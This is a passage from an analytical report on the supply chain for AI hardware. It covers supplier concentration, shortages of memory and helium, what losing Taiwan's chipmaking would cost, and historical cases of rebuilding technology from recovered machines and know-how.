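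The figures also vary in quality. Akimitsu grades each one, from official statistics, such as the US Geological Survey's figures for gallium, down to stand-ins for something nobody measures directly. The memory and packaging scores use shares reported by market-research firms, and these can change from quarter to quarter. Where a source groups small suppliers together, Akimitsu leaves them out of the sum of squares, so the true score may be slightly higher. The old figure for Taiwan appears in a table labelled as 2025 market figures. The same table gives one company 86% of AI accelerators, while Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has about 65% of the computing capacity sold. Both may be right, because Nvidia charges more per unit of capacity, but 86% adds about 7,400 points to the score and 65% adds about 4,200.

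### When a cheap input matters

Concentration may let a supplier raise its price, or it may leave buyers with nothing to buy. Akimitsu's central argument concerns which of these is the real threat. Let C be the cost of making one unit of a product, p the price of an input, and x the quantity of that input in each unit. The input's share of the cost is

θ = p × x / C

For a company that already uses the cheapest workable mix of inputs, a small rise in p increases C according to

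percentage rise in C = θ × percentage rise in p

If memory makes up 40% of an accelerator's cost, a 10% rise in the price of memory makes the accelerator 4% more expensive. If a mineral makes up 0.01% of the cost, a hundredfold rise in its price adds only about 1%. The smaller an input's share of the cost, the less its price matters, but every accelerator still needs the same quantity of it. A manufacturer that cannot get the input at any price cannot make any accelerators, so the threat from a cheap input is that it becomes unavailable.

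Gallium is Akimitsu's main example, and it easily passes the first half of the test. The world produced about 909 tonnes of primary gallium in 2025. At an illustrative price of $1,000 a kilogram, all of it would cost $909 million, less than Nvidia's average revenue for one day. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026), Nvidia's revenue was $115.8 billion in the three months to 25 October 2026, or nearly $1.3 billion a day.

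The second half is less convincing, because the processor and memory in an accelerator are mainly silicon. Gallium goes into parts around them, such as efficient power supplies and the lasers in some optical links. Akimitsu lists no substitute for gallium, which may be true for a gallium nitride transistor, but a power supply can use silicon transistors instead if it can tolerate more waste heat. A complete loss of gallium would probably force engineers to redesign servers and accept worse performance, which would delay production but not end it. China's ban on gallium exports to the United States in 2024 raised the price elsewhere, but Nvidia's revenue still doubled over the past year. This is weak evidence about a worldwide loss, because the ban covered only one country.

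Glass cloth is a better example. It makes up a tiny part of an accelerator's cost, but a large package made without the right cloth may fail. Rare-earth magnets, which are used in precision motors, are another good example because the usual alternative has about a tenth of the magnetic strength.

Mineral supply is usually concentrated because few countries process the mineral, not because few have the ore. China has 1.3% of the world's cobalt reserves but refines 79% of the world's cobalt. It has about a third of graphite reserves but processes 93% of the graphite. Gallium has no mines, because producers extract it from the liquid that alumina refineries use to process bauxite. Western companies refine about a third of the world's alumina but recover almost none of the gallium, and Akimitsu cites an estimate that existing alumina and zinc plants could yield five times the present supply.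 Germany, Hungary and Kazakhstan stopped producing gallium when cheaper Chinese metal arrived. Other countries could therefore rebuild much of this supply, but a private company has little reason to do so if Chinese producers can undercut it as soon as it opens.

### Several suppliers with one dependence

The three memory makers all use ASML's EUV machines for their newest DRAM. SK Hynix also relies on TSMC for the bottom chip in its latest memory stacks, so an accident at TSMC could reduce the supply of memory as well as processors.

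The designers of accelerators are even less independent of one another. Nvidia competes with Google, whose chips Broadcom helps to develop. Maruccia's *TSMC struggles to meet surging AI chip demand amid data center boom*, citing an article in The Information, reports that Nvidia and Broadcom both asked TSMC for more production in early 2026 and that TSMC refused both. In The Straits Times' *Taiwan chip giant TSMC says net profit hit record in third quarter* (2026), the market analyst Zavier Wong said of TSMC, "Every leading AI chip still runs through its factories". The HHI outside China rises to nearly 10,000 if accelerators are counted by manufacturer rather than by designer.

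Alternatives to TSMC's packaging have the same weakness. Intel's method, EMIB-T, connects the chips through small silicon bridges inside the substrate instead of a large interposer. This avoids one scarce part, but the method still needs a large, flat substrate and therefore the film and glass cloth. Taiwanese analysts cited by TecnoAndroid expect it to provide the equivalent of only 15,000 to 20,000 CoWoS wafers a month in 2027. GlobalFoundries, an American chipmaker, has agreed to produce interposers in the United States from 2028, but for TSMC's own process.

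Buyers can find some of these dependences by asking each supplier who its own suppliers are. They are less likely to learn that two suppliers are counting on the same spare capacity, because each may keep its contracts secret.

### What limits output in late 2026

The scarcest part determines how many accelerators the industry can finish. In simplified form,

finished accelerators = the smallest of (processors available, memory stacks available ÷ stacks per accelerator, packages available)

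Extra processors can't be used without extra memory. The research firm SemiAnalysis, cited by The Decoder, calculated that TSMC could make about 700,000 more of Nvidia's Rubin processors if it redirected a quarter of the 3-nanometre wafers now used for smartphones. If each processor had eight memory stacks, as in Nvidia's previous generation, they would need 5.6 million more stacks.

Memory appears to be the tightest limit. On 28 October 2026, SK Hynix warned that the memory shortage could last through 2030, and it has already promised more than half of its 2027 and 2028 capacity to customers under long-term agreements (Ganglani, 2026, *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says*). Analysts cited in Maruccia's *Chipmakers on track to meet only 60% of AI memory demand* expect high-bandwidth memory supply to meet only about 60% of demand by the end of 2027. Nvidia's commitments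 to buy supplies and capacity rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in three months, mainly because of multi-year memory contracts.

SK Hynix's forecast deserves some caution because the company benefits when customers expect a long shortage. Its operating profit was about 80% of revenue in its latest quarter. IDC (2026), a market research firm, attributes part of the shortage to manufacturers deliberately putting profit ahead of volume. Manufacturers also limit production because a memory plant brings heavy losses when demand collapses. SK Hynix's shares have lost half their value since the middle of the year because investors fear that AI spending will slow.

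Processor wafers are probably the next limit. TSMC's chief executive told investors early in 2026 that its most advanced lines could meet only a third of demand. That ratio may exaggerate the gap, because customers who expect rationing have a reason to order more than they need. But SemiAnalysis also expected TSMC's 3-nanometre lines to run above their nominal capacity in the second half of the year, and the shortage to last at least two years. The memory shortage eases the problem somewhat, because it makes phones more expensive, people buy fewer of them, and TSMC can use the spare wafers for AI.

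Packaging capacity remains tight but is expanding faster. In October TSMC promised to provide enough CoWoS capacity for its customers, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026). Later that month Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* described a possible price rise, which TSMC had not confirmed, and a new problem with longer test times. Blackwell reportedly takes three to four times as long to test as the previous generation, and Rubin could take up to seven times as long. Each testing machine therefore handles fewer chips, so TSMC or its partners need many more machines to maintain output.

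Electricity limits individual data centres more clearly than it limits the production of accelerators. Nvidia would struggle to double its sales if most customers had no power for the chips, and it reported that hyperscalers had put its new Rubin systems to work within about a month. But customers may have planned those sites years ago. Power could become the main constraint once those sites are full, especially if memory makers catch up with demand sooner than they predict.

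### What money can expand within two years

Investment can expand packaging capacity fairly quickly. Industry estimates cited by Tom's Hardware put TSMC's capacity at more than 106,000 wafers a month in 2026 and its target for 2027 at 227,000. TecnoAndroid gives a slower increase, from 130,000 at the end of 2026 to 260,000 at the end of 2028. By either estimate, TSMC would roughly double its capacity in one or two years, even though some equipment now takes eight months to arrive. Nvidia is also paying other companies to add capacity. Hardwareluxx's *NVIDIA verdoppelt Umsatz und Gewinn* (2026) reports agreements worth nearly $3 billion with Amkor and investments of billions more at SPIL, both packaging companies. Kinsus, a substrate maker, plans to expand the capacity it reserves for Nvidia by more than 3.5 times, which will help only if the supply of film and glass cloth grows too.

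Existing factories can also change what they make. Memory companies can convert phone-memory lines to high-bandwidth memory, and TSMC can switch wafers from phone processors to AI processors. These changes leave less for other customers and stop once most of the capacity goes to AI. SemiAnalysis forecasts that AI will already account for 86% of TSMC's 3-nanometre output in 2027.

New chip plants take longer. *From AI Data Centres to Your Next Smartphone*, from the Canadian think tank CIGI, puts the time to build and equip one at two years or more. SK Hynix's new plants will bring no relief before late 2027, according to *The United States’ Accelerating Memory Chip Crunch*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. TSMC has nearly 25 construction projects under way, and in October it announced another 3-nanometre plant in Taiwan, which it expects to start mass production in the first half of 2028.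 Some of these plants will open within two years, but only because TSMC started them earlier, and customers cannot make an unbuilt plant open sooner by offering more money now.

The supply of EUV machines also limits new plants. ASML can expand production, but Zeiss has to grind more mirrors first, and the equipment and training for that take years. Establishing a second manufacturer would take even longer, however much money was available. Large transformers, gas turbines and transmission lines also often take more than two years from order to operation. A rich developer may be able to buy another customer's place in the queue, but that delays the other customer's data centre.

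## How long does recovery take when a link breaks?

Few supply failures require a new chip plant. Usually somebody repairs the damage or buyers find another source, and the harm depends on whether stocks last until then. Since 2024, a hurricane and a war have interrupted supplies needed for AI hardware, and a boom in demand has left the industry short of memory chips.

### The quartz mines at Spruce Pine

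In late September 2024, Hurricane Helene dropped about two feet of rain on Spruce Pine, the North Carolina town that supplies the quartz that lines most crucibles for molten silicon. The storm cut the town's power, roads and railway but did little damage to the quartz processing plants. Sibelco and The Quartz Corp, the two companies that mine the quartz, stopped work on 26 September. Sibelco resumed production about two weeks later, and The Quartz Corp also restarted that autumn.

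The Quartz Corp told customers that it kept safety stocks in several places and did not expect a shortage. No major wafer maker announced a cut in output. But a two-week stop is a mild test. If it had lasted a year, chipmakers would probably have outbid solar-panel manufacturers, which use most of the crucibles, and tried to cover the remaining shortfall with quartz from smaller mines or synthetic quartz.

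### Helium during the Iran war

The helium supply has taken much longer to recover. Chip plants use helium to cool wafers, find leaks and deposit thin layers of material. Producers separate it from natural gas, and Qatar supplied about a third of the world's total. The war between Iran, the United States and Israel began in February 2026 and closed the Strait of Hormuz, Qatar's shipping route. On 18 March, Iranian strikes halted all production at Ras Laffan, the complex that makes Qatar's helium, according to Trivium's *Party Balloon Shortage*. Qatar estimated that the damage alone would cut its helium exports by 14% a year and that repairs might take up to five years, according to Hindustan Times' *Iran War Chokes Off Helium Supply Critical for AI*.

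Helium is hard to store because it travels as a liquid at −269°C and boils away after about 45 days in a transport tank, according to Báo Hà Tĩnh's *Khủng hoảng heli bủa vây ngành chip và bán dẫn*. About 200 of these tanks were stuck in the strait when the war began (Oman Observer's *A helium shortage threatens the chip industry*). The United States had sold its federal helium reserve in 2024. TrendForce reported that TSMC had more than two months of stock, and that Samsung and SK Hynix expected theirs to last several months. Trivium thought that leading Asian chipmakers might keep running for up to six months if they also recycled the gas, while small plants in mainland China could run out within weeks.

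No other gas can replace helium at a reasonable price. A physicist interviewed for Marketplace's *Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?* (2026) said neon might cost 10,000 times as much. Buyers therefore had to find another source of helium, and Taiwan appeared poorly placed to do so. Hsiao (2026), in *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch*, put Qatar's share of the island's rare-gas imports at nearly 88% in 2025, up from 46% four years earlier. TrendForce had passed on a much lower estimate, about 30%, for helium alone. Rare gases also include neon and argon, which may explain part of the gap.

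Taiwan replaced most of that supply within months. According to United Daily News' *美氦氣供應躍市場大贏家* (2026), Qatar's share of Taiwan's rare-gas imports fell to about 30% in the first half of 2026, while the American share rose from under 4% to nearly 60%. These figures include two months before the strait closed, so the change since then was probably larger. South Korea made a similar switch. American helium exports rose by 70%, Báo Hà Tĩnh reports, and the price for immediate delivery tripled.

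The war hardly affected chip production. Ten weeks in, TechInsights' *The Iran War's Helium disconnect update* found no measurable effect on chip sales or output. GlobalFoundries expected to lose about half a percentage point of profit margin per quarter. In November, a chemist told Marketplace that she had not heard of any plant closing. Chipmakers have reason to reassure investors, and one chemist's impression is weak evidence. But TSMC's record profit in the third quarter would be hard to explain if it had been short of helium.

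The helium shortage continued, so some buyers must have gone without. Trivium estimates that chipmaking uses 20% to 25% of the world's helium. If a third of the supply disappeared, nobody else produced more, and chipmakers still bought their usual amount, everyone else would get over 40% less. Airgas, an American supplier, told one customer to expect at most half its normal deliveries.

Chipmakers could keep their helium supply by paying three times the price because hospitals, laboratories and balloon sellers also use helium, and some of them bought less. This complicates Akimitsu's argument that a cheap input threatens production by becoming unavailable rather than by becoming expensive. But chipmakers have no other industry to outbid for an input that only they use, such as an EUV machine.

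### Drone strikes on data centres

In March 2026, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and damaged a third in Bahrain. AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026) explains that Amazon divides each region into at least three zones, each with its own data centres. If one building fails, others in its zone normally take over. The zones are far enough apart that a single fire should not reach two of them, but they are all within 100 kilometres of each other, so the distance gives little protection against a military campaign.

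Six months later, Amazon announced that it could not restore the Bahrain facility or one of the three zones in the Emirates, according to Hindustan Times' *Amazon's AWS unable to restore Bahrain cloud facility, one UAE data zone* (2026). Customers who had stored data only in that zone lost access to their data. Amazon said in a statement quoted in Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to quit Middle East data centers* that most customers had already moved to other regions, using backups or copying data that was still accessible. Amazon gave no date for reopening either site.

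An AI developer could protect its models in the same way. The weights of a trillion-parameter model take up about two terabytes at two bytes per parameter, so copies fit on a few ordinary disks. The chips are harder to replace. Amazon's customers could move because other regions had room for them, but few regions would have room for a developer that lost the 470,000 H100-equivalents at Amazon's Indiana campus.

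The strikes did not noticeably delay frontier AI. The largest known training sites were in the United States, and laboratories continued to release models throughout the year. The war may have affected future capacity more. Tom's Hardware reports that OpenAI was expected to take a fifth of a planned five-gigawatt complex in the Emirates, but had not signed a lease more than a year after the announcement. The plan may also have stalled for reasons unrelated to the war.

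### The memory shortage of 2025 and 2026

Memory ran short even though nothing in the industry broke, because manufacturers moved wafers from ordinary DRAM to high-bandwidth memory for accelerators and demand grew faster than they could build plants. Reuters reported in December 2025 that manufacturers' DRAM stocks had fallen from at least 13 weeks' supply in late 2024 to between two and four weeks by October 2025. An estimate in Blocks and Files' *Memory semiconductor supercycle set to run through 2028* (2026) put DRAM prices 171% higher than a year earlier.

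AI companies could again outbid other customers. According to Maruccia, some computer makers have lowered the performance of their products, and Micron closed Crucial, its consumer brand. Hively (2026) reports in *There is no end in sight for the GPU supply problem* that graphics cards have also become more expensive. Williams (2026), in *Between a Rock and a Hard Place*, describes American companies weighing whether to buy ordinary DRAM from China. Yet Nvidia's revenue doubled over the year, so the shortage limited the growth of AI hardware without reversing it. Nobody has published a reliable estimate of how many accelerators manufacturers would have made with unlimited memory.

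Recovery depends on new plants, most of which will open in 2027 or 2028. Maruccia cites an estimate that annual output would have to grow by about 12% to close the gap, while the research firm Counterpoint expects it to grow by 7.5%. If the plants open as demand weakens, the shortage could turn into a glut. Howell (2026) also raises this risk in *Beyond the Memory Cycle*.

### What economists measured after earlier disasters

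These four cases mostly ended well for AI, but they are too few to establish how much damage a failed supplier usually does. Jean-Noël Barrot and Julien Sauvagnat studied the question on a larger scale in *Input Specificity and the Propagation of Idiosyncratic Shocks in Production Networks* (2016). American accounting rules require listed companies to name any customer that accounts for more than 10% of their sales. Barrot and Sauvagnat used these disclosures to link suppliers with customers from 1978 to 2013, and looked at what happened when a major natural disaster struck a supplier's home county.

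A customer's sales growth fell by two to three percentage points after one of its suppliers was hit. The damage came mainly from suppliers of specialised inputs, which Barrot and Sauvagnat identified by research spending, patents or the kind of goods sold. They estimate that each dollar of sales a supplier lost cost its customers $2.40 in sales. The customers' other suppliers lost sales as well, because a company that lacks one part stops buying the parts that go with it. In AI, a halt at TSMC would therefore hurt SK Hynix, even if every memory plant in South Korea kept working.

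In *Supply Chain Disruptions* (2021), Vasco Carvalho, Makoto Nirei, Yukiko Saito and Alireza Tahbaz-Salehi traced the effects of Japan's March 2011 earthquake using a credit-reporting agency's records of who traded with whom among hundreds of thousands of Japanese firms. They compared firms outside the disaster area that had suppliers or customers inside it with similar firms that had neither. Sales growth was roughly three to four percentage points lower for firms with affected suppliers, and about three points lower for firms with affected customers. Firms two or more links away had smaller losses. The area produced less than 5% of Japan's output, but the disaster and its aftermath reduced national growth by 0.47 percentage points in the following year.

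Both studies' estimates of a few percentage points are averages over many suppliers, most of them much easier to replace than TSMC. In *Input Linkages and the Transmission of Shocks* (2019), Christoph Boehm, Aaron Flaaen and Nitya Pandalai-Nayar studied firms with fewer alternatives, the American subsidiaries of Japanese companies, after the same earthquake. The subsidiaries' output fell about as much as their imports of Japanese parts, as one would expect if they could substitute almost nothing for those parts in the first few months.

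### If Taiwan stopped making chips

Taiwan makes nearly all the newest accelerator chips made outside China and does most of the advanced packaging. An earthquake, a blockade or a war could each interrupt that work, but for very different lengths of time.

Earthquakes are the best-understood cause of a break. A magnitude 7.2 earthquake in April 2024 was Taiwan's strongest in 25 years, but TSMC had more than 70% of its machines running again within ten hours and all of its plants fully recovered within three days. It estimated its losses at about NT$3 billion ($92 million). Damage from a stronger or closer earthquake could take months to repair. The 2011 earthquake in Japan badly damaged a plant at Naka owned by Renesas, which makes chips for cars. Renesas restarted production after nearly three months and restored normal supply after about six. A similar interruption at all of TSMC's main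 plants would be extremely expensive, but most of the buildings, machines and engineers would still be there.

A blockade could stop TSMC's plants without damaging them. Taiwan imports nearly all its fuel. More than 40% of its electricity comes from gas, and its rules have required importers to keep only about 11 days' supply. The government could keep chip plants powered for longer than that by burning more coal, cutting power to homes and giving the plants priority. But TSMC also needs foreign chemicals, spare parts and gases. Taiwan's chip industry association has urged the government to stockpile helium and keep more natural gas in reserve, according to United Daily News. After a blockade ended, new chips would be slow to arrive, because a wafer spends about three months in an advanced plant and a sudden stop can ruin unfinished wafers.

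War could destroy the plants or cut them off permanently. In 2021, Boston Consulting Group and the Semiconductor Industry Association estimated that replacing Taiwan's contract chipmaking would take at least three years and $350 billion. The cost would be higher now, since the industry has grown. Three years is probably too short for the most advanced plants. TSMC said it had 56% of the world's EUV machines in 2024, or roughly 150. At 44 a year, ASML would need more than three years to replace them, even if it sold to nobody else.

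Plants elsewhere could provide some supply sooner:

- **Arizona.** TSMC announced its first plant there with a capacity of 20,000 wafers a month, about 1.4% of the company's total for all types of chip in 2024. A second is due to start in 2027, and TSMC eventually wants about 30% of its capacity for 2-nanometre and finer chips in Arizona. Without Taiwan, these chips would also need packaging elsewhere.
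- **Japan.** TSMC's first plant in Kumamoto makes older kinds of chip, for cars and cameras. Rapidus, a government-backed newcomer, plans to mass-produce 2-nanometre chips from 2027 but has never run a commercial plant.
- **Samsung and Intel.** Both can make advanced processors, and both have or are building plants in the United States. They have struggled to match TSMC's share of working chips per wafer, and they could not quickly add enough capacity to replace it.

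If Nvidia moved production to Samsung, engineers would have to redo much of the design and testing because each manufacturer has its own rules for laying out circuits. That work usually takes a year or more. A war might also interrupt shipping from South Korea. A handful of East Asian facilities make high-bandwidth memory (Freed, Pilz and colleagues, 2026, *High Bandwidth Memory*).

As a rough judgement, losing Taiwan would cut the supply of new accelerators outside China by around 90% in the first year. Redesigned chips from Samsung and Intel might replace some of that supply in the second and third years. Full recovery would probably take four years or more.

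### Why existing chips would keep working

Once it leaves the factory, an accelerator needs electricity, cooling and occasional repairs, but no more wafers or helium. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* puts the power demand of the world's AI chips at more than 10 gigawatts, about twice New York City's. If new supply ended, the losses would therefore depend on how quickly the existing chips failed.

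Meta published unusually detailed figures in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). During 54 days of training on 16,384 H100 chips, it recorded 148 interruptions from faulty processors and 72 from faulty high-bandwidth memory. If every one of these faults had permanently destroyed a chip, the yearly failure rate would have been

(148 + 72) / 16,384 × 365 / 54 ≈ 9%

The rate of permanent loss is probably lower, because technicians can fix some faults by restarting a machine or replacing a part. In a long shortage, they could also take parts from failed servers to repair others. Fans, power supplies and optical cables would need replacing too, but these have more suppliers.

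Cloud companies typically write off servers over five or six years, mainly because newer chips do more work for the same electricity. That reason would no longer apply if there were no newer chips to buy. A Google executive said in 2025 that the company still had seven- and eight-year-old AI chips in full use. Epoch AI estimates that the total capacity of the world's AI chips tripled in 2025, so about two-thirds of it was less than a year old at the end of that year.

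### How far behind the field would fall

A simple calculation gives the size of the setback. Let K₀ be the computing capacity at the start, N the new capacity that would have arrived during the year, L the share of it that is lost, and d the share of old chips that fail. At the end of the year, capacity is

K₁ = (1 − d) × K₀ + (1 − L) × N

Suppose capacity starts at 1 and would have tripled to 3. New supply would then have been 2. If 90% is lost and no chips fail, 0.2 arrives and capacity reaches 1.2, which is 40% of the expected level. To turn this into a delay, one asks when capacity would have reached 1.2 on the old path. That path grows as 3ᵗ, where t is in years, so

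t = ln(1.2) / ln(3) ≈ 0.17 years

or about two months. At the end of the year, the field is therefore about ten months behind.

The table covers different losses, durations and failure rates. Beyond the first year, the assumptions are that the surviving factories do not expand and that capacity would have kept tripling without the loss.

| New supply lost | Duration | Chips failing each year | Capacity at the end (start = 1) | Share of expected level | Months behind |
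|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 year | 0% | 2.0 | 67% | 4 |
| 90% | 1 year | 0% | 1.2 | 40% | 10 |
| 90% | 1 year | 10% | 1.1 | 37% | 11 |
| 100% | 1 year | 10% | 0.9 | 30% | 13 |
| 90% | 2 years | 0% | 1.4 | 16% | 20 |
| 90% | 2 years | 10% | 1.2 | 13% | 22 |
| 90% | 3 years | 0% | 1.6 | 6% | 31 |

How long the loss lasts matters much more than how often chips fail. Even if a tenth of all chips failed every year, a two-year loss would cause a delay only about two months longer than if no chips failed. But failures would eventually cancel out a small supply of new chips. In the 90% case, capacity would stop growing in the first year if 20% of the old chips failed.

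The first few months would be easier than the table suggests because buyers would still be installing chips they had already bought. Epoch AI's figures imply that about 4 million H100-equivalents had been sold but were not yet running at the end of 2025. Installing them would raise working capacity by a quarter, which is more than two months' growth at the old rate.

The delay after supply returns depends on whether companies kept building plants during the disruption. Suppose 90% of one year's supply is lost, but construction continues and companies deliver everything planned for the second year. Capacity then reaches 7.2 times its starting level instead of 9, and the field is only about two months behind. If construction also stopped, and companies deliver in the second year only what they had planned for the first, capacity reaches 3.2 times its starting level and the field is still 11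 months behind. A short blockade might resemble the first case, and a war that destroyed TSMC's plants would be worse than the second.

The assumption that capacity would keep tripling may also be wrong. Epoch AI warns that spending on AI hardware may not keep growing rapidly after 2026. If capacity had been expected only to double in a year, losing 90% of new supply would leave it at 55% of the expected level instead of 40%, but still about ten months behind schedule.

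A ten-month delay in computing capacity might delay better models by less than ten months, because methods would keep improving. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. At that rate, 1.2 units of capacity could do the work that took about 3.4 units a year earlier. But researchers need computing for their experiments, so the delay would probably slow progress in methods too.

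### Moving computing capacity to the frontier laboratories

The calculation so far covers all the world's computing capacity, but the five leading American laboratories used only about 6.1 million of the roughly 16 million H100-equivalents working at the end of 2025. In a shortage, they could try to obtain some of the rest.

If 90% of a year's new supply were lost, the world would have about 19.2 million H100-equivalents instead of 48 million. If the laboratories kept their 6.1 million and acquired half of the rest, they would have about 12.7 million, slightly more than twice what they started with. They would be about four months behind if they had expected to triple their capacity that year, and about six months behind if they had expected to quadruple it.

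Much of this transfer could happen through ordinary business decisions. Google assigns about half of its AI computing to its cloud business, according to Epoch AI, and could decline to renew some customers' contracts. Meta could run simpler advertising systems. Anthropic and OpenAI could offer higher rents to data centre owners that now serve other cloud customers, as Anthropic did when it took over SpaceXAI's Memphis data centre.

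A large training run needs thousands of similar chips with very fast connections between them, but much of the other capacity consists of older chips in scattered data centres. The laboratories could still use these to answer users' questions, which would free their best clusters for training. Chinese companies own about 5% of the world's capacity and would be unlikely to rent it to American laboratories during a war over Taiwan.

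The laboratories could make this transfer only once. In a second year without Taiwan, they would start with half of the other capacity already in use, and competition for the rest would hurt universities, hospitals and smaller companies much more.

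## Can chipmaking be rebuilt from recovered machines and know-how?

A chipmaker rebuilding after the loss of Taiwan could order new machines from ASML, but Chinese chipmakers cannot order its EUV machines. ASML says it has never sold one to a customer in China, and the United States has pressed the Netherlands since 2018 to block such sales. China's alternative is recovered technology, which here means old machines, second-hand parts and former employees of the manufacturer. If these are enough to produce a working machine within a few years, ASML is less of a chokepoint than its 100% share of the EUV market suggests.

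### What engineers can learn by taking a machine apart

An engineer who dismantles a machine can measure every part, analyse the metals and coatings, and trace the wiring. Tolerances are harder to work out. Suppose a shaft measures 20.003 millimetres. The designer may have asked for 20 millimetres and accepted an error of up to 0.005, or may have asked for exactly 20.003 because anything less makes the machine vibrate. Measuring the same shaft in ten machines would show how much it varies, but not how much it could vary before something failed.

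A finished part also reveals little about how it was made. In 2023 TechInsights took apart a Huawei phone and concluded from the dimensions of the circuits that SMIC had made the processor with a 7-nanometre process. TechInsights could not tell from the dimensions how many faulty chips SMIC had thrown away for each good one, which largely determines whether a process makes money.

Small gaps in know-how do so much damage in chipmaking because errors multiply. If a chip goes through n steps and each step leaves a fraction y of the chips intact, the share that works at the end is

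yield = yⁿ

Someone copying a chipmaking process could get every step almost right and still make almost no working chips, because an advanced chip takes roughly 1,000 steps. If each step succeeds on 99.99% of chips, about 90% of the chips work. At 99.9% per step, 37% work, and at 99%, only about four in 100,000 do.

### The Soviet copy of the B-29

In 1944 three American B-29 bombers made emergency landings in the Soviet Far East. The Soviet Union was not yet at war with Japan, so it interned the crews and kept the aircraft. In June 1945 Stalin ordered the designer Andrei Tupolev to copy them. Tupolev's engineers took one apart, flew another, and kept the third as a reference. Their copy, the Tu-4, first flew in May 1947, and Soviet factories built more than 800.

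Having the aircraft did not solve every problem. American mills had rolled its aluminium skin to fractions of an inch, but Soviet mills worked in millimetres. Thicker sheet would make the bomber too heavy and thinner sheet might make it too weak, so the engineers had to redo the strength calculations. Hundreds of factories and institutes also had to learn to make unfamiliar instruments and materials. The bomber used a Soviet engine descended from an American design that the country had built under licence in the 1930s.

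Boeing had also needed about two years to get from its prototype contract to a first flight, so copying was hardly faster than designing. Copying did give Soviet industry pressurised cabins and remote-controlled guns much sooner than it could have developed them alone. But by 1949, when the Tu-4 entered service, jet fighters could already catch it.

The Soviet project succeeded because the country had a large aircraft industry and complete bombers to study, and because a copied bomber can still fly if it is slightly heavier than the original. An EUV mirror allows much less error.

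### Could the world forget how to build a nuclear weapon?

*Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, by the sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995; reprinted in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines*, 1996), challenges the common assumption that technologies cannot be uninvented. It distinguishes tacit knowledge from explicit knowledge, which people can put into words or symbols and therefore store and copy. If explicit knowledge were enough to build a nuclear weapon, it could not be uninvented, because much of the relevant physics has long been public. If designers also need tacit knowledge, a break in weapons design of perhaps two generations could erase that knowledge, and later designers would have to reinvent the weapon.

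MacKenzie and Spinardi's first evidence is the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos. The physicist Eugene Wigner told a colleague not to bother joining, because designing a bomb would be easy once somebody had produced the plutonium. Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's future director, thought about six people could solve the theoretical problems. Within three years the laboratory had a technical staff of around 3,000 and had made more than 20,000 explosive castings for tests. MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly fifty current and retired weapons laboratory staff about how they worked. Many feared having to rely on computer models once nuclear testing ended.

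The third body of evidence is the spread of the bomb to other countries. In June 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave a Soviet courier a description and a detailed diagram of the plutonium bomb. The Soviet Union still took four years from the start of its all-out effort to its first test, compared with about three for the United States. Producing the plutonium took much of that time, however. Iraq bought a lot of equipment in the 1980s but lacked experienced people, and by 1991 it still had no final design.

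MacKenzie and Spinardi raise three objections to their own argument. First, newcomers now know that a nuclear weapon can be built, so governments are more willing to pay for one and engineers know which routes work. The Soviet programme, for example, could concentrate on plutonium at first, whereas the Americans had pursued two materials. Second, people can learn some of the same skills in related industries such as nuclear power. Third, a group content with a crude weapon might need less skill than any government programme has used so far.

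An American experiment in the 1960s also counts against them. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* describes how the Livermore laboratory asked three young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb from public information. They produced a design that the laboratory considered credible. But they did not have to build it, and when they wanted to test an idea, experienced staff worked out what the result would have been. The experiment therefore shows that capable outsiders can design a bomb, which MacKenzie and Spinardi largely accept, but it does not show how hard they would have found it to manufacture one.

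The argument has held up best in this weaker form, in which losing tacit knowledge slows a return but does not prevent it. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, treats the erosion of tacit knowledge as only one part of "unmaking" a weapons complex, alongside the loss of its materials and institutions.

### Relearning how to make Fogbank

The United States has had to relearn how to make Fogbank, a secret material in the W76, a warhead carried by submarines. In 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains American warheads, began preparing to refurbish the W76 and needed more Fogbank. GAO, Congress's auditor, found in its 2009 report *Nuclear Weapons* that the NNSA had kept few records of how Fogbank was made in the 1980s. Almost all the experts had retired or left, and only a small pilot plant remained.

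The agency planned to build a new factory, practise in the pilot plant and consider an easier alternative material. The factory started about a year late. Money for the pilot plant went to other programmes for a time, and serious work on the alternative did not begin until 2007. In March of that year, the final batches of Fogbank proved faulty. The first refurbished warhead slipped by a year, to September 2008. The extra costs came to $69 million: $22 million for fixing Fogbank, $23 million for the alternative material and $24 million for keeping an assembly plant ready during the wait.

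Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Curating the Stockpile* cites a Los Alamos account that traces the fault to a missing impurity. The old raw material had contained it, but a modern cleaning process removed it. The original workers had not known that the impurity mattered, so they had no tacit knowledge of it to pass on, and even perfect records and a full team of veterans might not have helped.

GAO puts much of the blame on management and notes that the factory's late start almost exactly matched the delay to the warhead. In a reply reproduced by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, the NNSA said the trouble was normal for a new production line, had been made worse by retirements, and had been solved. Either way, the agency could afford the overrun, which was under 3% of the programme's estimated cost in 2006 of $2.7 billion. But it had the original product to examine, a pilot plant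 and a national network of laboratories, and it was missing one material. A country rebuilding lithography has to solve many such problems, and some will appear only after it has solved the earlier ones.

### What Reuters found in Shenzhen

In December 2025, Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* reported that a secret laboratory in Shenzhen had completed a prototype EUV machine early that year. The machine could generate EUV light but had not made a working chip. Huawei coordinates the wider effort, which involves thousands of engineers at companies and state institutes. The government wants working chips from the prototype by 2028, but people close to the project think 2030 is more realistic.

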